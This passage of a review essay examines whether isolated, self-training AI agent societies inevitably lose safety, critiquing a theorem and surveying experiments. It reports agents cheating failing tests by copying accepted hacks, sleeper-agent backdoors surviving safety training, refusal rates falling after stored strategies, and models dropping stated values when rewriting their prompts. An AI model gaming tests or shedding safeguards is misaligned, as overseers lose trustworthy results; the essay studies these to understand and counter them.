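| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
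| 1,000 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.75 |

More synthetic data slows the growth of the error but doesn't stop it. Keeping the old data stops the growth, even though real examples make up only 1% of the total by generation 100. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves similar results when the inputs vary between generations.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models that they trained on children's stories. The models got worse over the generations when synthetic stories replaced the originals, but stayed as good or improved when the stories accumulated. In image models, however, error still rose slowly with accumulated data, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

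Accumulating data keeps the error from growing without limit, but it doesn't make synthetic data as good as real data. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that even a small share of low-quality synthetic data can stop a linear model from improving with more data as it would on real data alone. This is compatible with the positive result, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues only asked whether the error stays bounded.

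### A society that learns only from itself

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, apply a similar idea to values. They claim that no society of AI agents can keep learning, remain completely isolated from people and stay safe at the same time. In their model, the agents together write *N* texts in each round, perhaps after filtering out some drafts. Each agent then trains only on those *N* texts.

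Let *P*<sub>*t*</sub> be the distribution from which the texts are drawn in round *t*, and let π* be the ideal distribution, in which each possible text appears as often as it should by human standards. Wang and colleagues measure misalignment by the KL divergence between the two, the same measure developers use to limit how far RLHF moves a model.

Here the divergence is the average of log(π*(*z*)/*P*<sub>*t*</sub>(*z*)) over texts *z* drawn from the ideal distribution, so it is large when the agents rarely write texts that are common in the ideal distribution. It doesn't measure harm. Suppose a question has two good replies, and ideally the agents would give each half the time. Agents that give one 90% of the time and the other 10% have a divergence of 0.51, though they never say anything harmful. Agents that give each good reply 45% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time have a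 divergence of only 0.11.

### What the data processing inequality allows

The agents are isolated, by Wang and colleagues' definition, if their next state depends on their present state but not on π* in any other way. Everything the later agents know about human values must then have come through the first agents. The data processing inequality states that processing can't add information about the original source, just as a photocopy of a photograph can't show more of the scene than the photograph does. If Θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the state of all the agents in round *t*, then

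*I*(π*; Θ<sub>*t*+1</sub>) ≤ *I*(π*; Θ<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Wang and colleagues conclude that this information "inevitably decays", but the inequality uses "less than or equal to", so the information could also stay constant. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show that if a model trains only to imitate its predecessor and has unlimited samples, the best it can do is become an exact copy, which neither improves nor drifts. Any loss has to come from limited samples or imperfect training, and the inequality doesn't determine how large those effects are.

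A more basic problem is that Wang and colleagues treat π* as a single fixed distribution. Mutual information measures a reduction in uncertainty, and a fixed quantity has no uncertainty to reduce. The mutual information is therefore zero in every round, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. Every agent also meets the isolation condition, even one under constant human supervision, because its next state can't vary with something that never varies.

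Treating human values as uncertain would repair the argument. Suppose there are eight equally likely sets of values, and developers train the first agents on the true one. The agents' state could then contain up to three bits of information about which set is true, and the state of their isolated successors could never contain more than the first agents' did. But this wouldn't show whether agents act on those values, because agents that understood exactly what people want and did the opposite would still have all three bits.

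The limit on information also doesn't prevent isolated agents from becoming safer. Suppose 70% of what they write is safe, and a filter they learned in their original training removes half the harmful texts and none of the safe ones. If the filter keeps working, the ratio of safe to harmful texts doubles each round. Ignoring sampling error, the safe share rises to 82% after one round, 90% after two and almost 99% after five, with no new information from outside.

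### Behaviours too rare to sample

The rest of Wang and colleagues' argument is about behaviour that appears too rarely for the agents to learn from it. If a text has probability *p* of showing the behaviour, the chance that the agents' training set of *N* texts contains no example of it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. When *p* is 1/*N*, this is about 37%.

What happens next depends on an assumption that Wang and colleagues call locality of maintenance. If a round's texts contain neither a behaviour *A* nor anything close to it, then training reduces the behaviour's probability by at least a fixed fraction η on average, apart from a remainder *r*<sub>*N*</sub>:

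average *P*<sub>*t*+1</sub>(*A*) ≤ (1 − η) *P*<sub>*t*</sub>(*A*) + *r*<sub>*N*</sub>.

This is plausible for some behaviours, since neural networks often forget what they no longer practise. But the sleeper agents that Anthropic trained kept inserting vulnerabilities into code after safety training that gave them no reason to. Training on one kind of text can also affect behaviour that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments where one model, prompted to be obsessed with cats, wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights, so it may not be general. Where the effect does occur, texts with no visible connection to a behaviour would have to count as "close to" it. Few rounds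 would then contain nothing close to the behaviour, so the assumption would seldom apply.

Theorem 2.1, the main theorem, applies when the ideal distribution gives some kind of safe text a probability of at least δ, but the agents write it, or anything close to it, with a probability of at most *c*/*N*. According to the theorem, this kind of text will tend to become even rarer. The divergence then grows, because the lost probability goes either to harmful texts or to a narrower range of safe ones.

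The theorem assumes that most of the damage has already happened. Suppose δ is 1%, *c* is 1 and the agents write 100,000 texts per round. The theorem then applies only if they already write this kind of safe text at most a thousandth as often as they should. Agents that began well aligned would write about 1,000 such texts in the first round, and the chance of their writing none is less than 1 in 10<sup>436</sup>. The theorem therefore gives a reason why agents might not recover a behaviour they have nearly lost, but doesn't show that aligned agents will lose it.

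The argument has more force for behaviour that is rare from the start, such as the right response to someone who is planning an attack. If that response appears less than once in *N* texts, the agents will often train without an example of it. This is a real risk, but KL divergence is a poor measure of it. The divergence hardly changes when agents lose a behaviour that should appear once in 100,000 texts, even if the loss could lead to deaths.

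Random sampling could also gradually eliminate common behaviour over many rounds. Zenil and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the proportions in one round's sample become the probabilities for the next. They measure diversity as the chance that two random texts are of different kinds, and show that it falls on average by a fraction 1/*N* per round, where *N* is the number of texts sampled each round. With 100 texts per round, diversity halves in about 69 rounds, and with 100,000 it takes about 69,000. In this model, a collapse to a single kind of text is inevitable if *N* stays fixed. But sampling error isn't biased towards harm, so if 99% of the texts are safe at the start, there is a 99% chance that the surviving kind is safe.

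Repeated sampling makes the agents' output less varied, which lowers its entropy. This also undermines an analogy with thermodynamics that Wang and colleagues rely on, in which safety is an ordered, low-entropy state that decays in a closed system the way heat spreads through a room.

The corollary to the theorem is much weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract, where Wang and colleagues call a safe, isolated, self-evolving society "impossible". The corollary applies if training reaches a stage where parts of the safe set have become too rare, and its conclusion is that isolated learning "typically" makes safety worse. Elsewhere, they write that "safety cannot be presumed to be a conserved quantity", which fairly summarizes what their argument supports.

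### Keeping a reference

Suppose some safe behaviour does decay by 10% every round. After 50 rounds it will be at 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or 0.5%, of its original level. Now suppose that 5% of each round's training data comes from a fixed reference set that shows the behaviour at the right rate, *r*. If the behaviour's rate is *p* in one round, its rate in the next is

0.95 × 0.9*p* + 0.05*r*,

which settles at about 34% of *r* instead of falling towards zero. If the reference supplied 1% of the data, the behaviour would settle at 9% of *r*, and if it supplied 20%, at 71%. A third of the right rate might still be dangerous, but the loss no longer compounds.

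Without the 10% decay, any constant share of reference data eventually closes the gap completely. Zenil and colleagues prove that the gap still closes if the share shrinks towards zero slowly enough. If the reference supplies 1/2 of the first round's data, 1/3 of the second's, 1/4 of the third's and so on, only 1% of the original gap is left after 99 rounds. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the gap remains forever. They conclude that a universal theorem of collapse would be too strong. Zenil was also the senior author of the paper that claimed to prove from undecidability that misalignment is inevitable.

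The reference can come from inside the system. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' model, no real data arrive after the first generation. If we count the stored data as part of the system's state, the system is isolated in Wang and colleagues' sense, yet its error stays bounded. A society of agents could likewise keep a copy of its original members and restore them if the current ones drifted too far. Wang and colleagues recommend a version of this. So the assumption that each round's texts replace everything before them matters more than the assumption that the agents are isolated. Developers can easily avoid such replacement by storing their old data and earlier versions of their models.

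An old reference can show agents how to handle the situations its authors thought of, but not new ones that arise as the agents become more capable. For those, the agents need an independent check on whether they are doing well. Zenil and colleagues point out that this check needn't be human text. A chess program can generate all its own games and still improve, because the rules determine who won, and a proof checker can reject a false proof without human help. But neither the rules of chess nor a proof checker can determine whether an agent is behaving well towards people.

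### What happens to safety in practice

Wang and colleagues tested two self-evolving systems built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, over 20 rounds. In one, a questioner agent set problems for a solver agent, and both updated their weights. In the other, agents talked to one another and stored summaries of what they learned. After each round, the researchers sent the agents 50 harmful requests, using prompts designed to defeat their safety training, and scored the severity of the responses from 1 to 5. In the system that updated its weights, average severity rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and accuracy fell on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly. In the system that stored summaries, vulnerability to attack increased more slowly, but TruthfulQA accuracy fell faster.

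These results are evidence that drift happens, but only weak evidence for the theorem. Both systems were isolated, so the experiment can't show whether outside data would have prevented the decline. The theorem is about agents that train to imitate a sample of their own texts, whereas one system used reinforcement learning and the other changed only its memories. The harmfulness score also started high.

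Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found larger effects. Every model they tested became less safe after training on data it had generated. They also had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model, solve software problems for three rounds and store the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its context, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, even though its weights had not changed.

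That agent was working on SWE-Bench, a standard set of real software problems, so it wasn't learning only from its own conversations. Outside information about whether code works doesn't necessarily help an agent remember which code it shouldn't write. Isolation is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for drift, and a reference set protects safety only if it contains examples of safe behaviour.

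### Was Moltbook a closed society?

Wang and colleagues also draw on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They call it a representative closed system and describe agents that founded a religion called Crustafarianism, discussed the destruction of human civilisation and proposed a compressed language for machines. The site attracted worldwide attention, and Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

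But humans were heavily involved. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much people were intervening. The agents' software normally activates them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. Among 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced, including the religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

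Timing is an imperfect sign, since an agent can post irregularly for other reasons, but Li found support for it when the site shut down for 44 hours and people had to reconnect their agents. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, compared with 36.9% overall. Even an agent that posts on schedule isn't isolated from people, because human-written files specify each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules (*When Agents Talk*, 2026).

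Moltbook doesn't match the theorem's account of learning either, because its agents were existing language models that read one another's posts, while the theorem is about models that train on what they write. Some of Wang and colleagues' cases also have simpler explanations. One of their examples of collapse is an agent that kept posting the same irrelevant compliment, but Li found that four accounts produced 32% of all comments on the site, so repetitive replies may just have been spam. In another case, an agent published a secret access key. They call this collusion, although the replies included advice to replace the key immediately.

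*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that Moltbook's overall range of topics soon stabilised, but individual agents remained diverse and kept changing their vocabulary. No lasting leaders or consensus emerged, which the paper attributes to the lack of a shared memory. Moltbook doesn't test isolated learning, though it may be a good place to study how people use agents to get attention.

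### Cheating that spreads between agents

Controlled experiments give better evidence that agents can influence one another for the worse. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, whose weights never changed. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Agents were instructed not to write code to get round the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete.

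In the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the work, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the record still showed other agents a method that worked, and 34% of those who saw the cheat there also cheated.

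Vaid then placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds.

So a group of agents can drift quickly without any retraining, which the theorem doesn't cover. The drift was also easier to reverse than the theorem suggests. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a different experiment, agents moved on to a second problem within the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.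 Most of the effect seems to have depended on what was still in the agent's context.

Other agents could also stop the cheating. In teams with one cheater whose work carried no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 after two warnings. The honest agents already knew the rule, so no information about human values had to come from outside. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite them.

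The choice of model mattered at least as much. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and never copied one. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and one kind of task, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. But one model that never cheats under these conditions is enough to show that agents don't have to pick up bad behaviour from their peers.

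### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, then repeatedly drafted a new version, tested it and decided whether to adopt it, until it declared itself finished or reached a limit, usually 20 revisions. In each of the 54 runs, the model was either free to do as it liked or had to make itself happier or better.

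Every model expressed honesty, clarity and curiosity in most of its runs, starting with the first prompt it wrote. These values persisted even in a GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended to 101 revisions. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped a core value it had stated earlier (honesty, helpfulness, safety or acknowledging uncertainty). Some of these losses happened because the model shortened its prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once cut its prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

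The study measured the content of the prompts rather than the models' behaviour. When Stroganov compared GPT-4o's answers before and after each of 20 prompt revisions it had made, a blind judge couldn't reliably tell which answers were better for any revision. The prompt could have changed completely without affecting behaviour, or stayed the same while behaviour changed for another reason. The weights also stayed fixed, so each new prompt came from a model with its original training intact. That training worked much like the fixed reference set in the earlier example. The results are encouraging about agents that edit their own instructions, but they provide little evidence about agents that retrain themselves.

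In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to control drift while a model repeatedly revised its own work. Their system combines changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern of the model's answers into a drift index. It stops the process if the index passes a threshold or the answers break essential rules. They tested it with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness, with up to 20 revision cycles per task.

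The average drift index was between 0.32 and 0.35 in programming, mathematics and truthfulness, below the threshold of 0.44. Quality rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, and the model broke no rules in either. Truthfulness improved by only 3.8%, and the model broke the rules 170 times in those tasks, more than half the time by making things up. Drift rose slightly on average, though it was flat or falling in 121 of the 189 tasks.

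The average is low partly because the system stops a task when its drift index gets too high. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many tasks reached a stable answer, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. Sahoo and colleagues used human ratings of drift to set the index's weights, so the safeguards relied partly on human judgement. The rules were easiest to keep when a computer could check them, as with program syntax, and hardest when they required factual knowledge.
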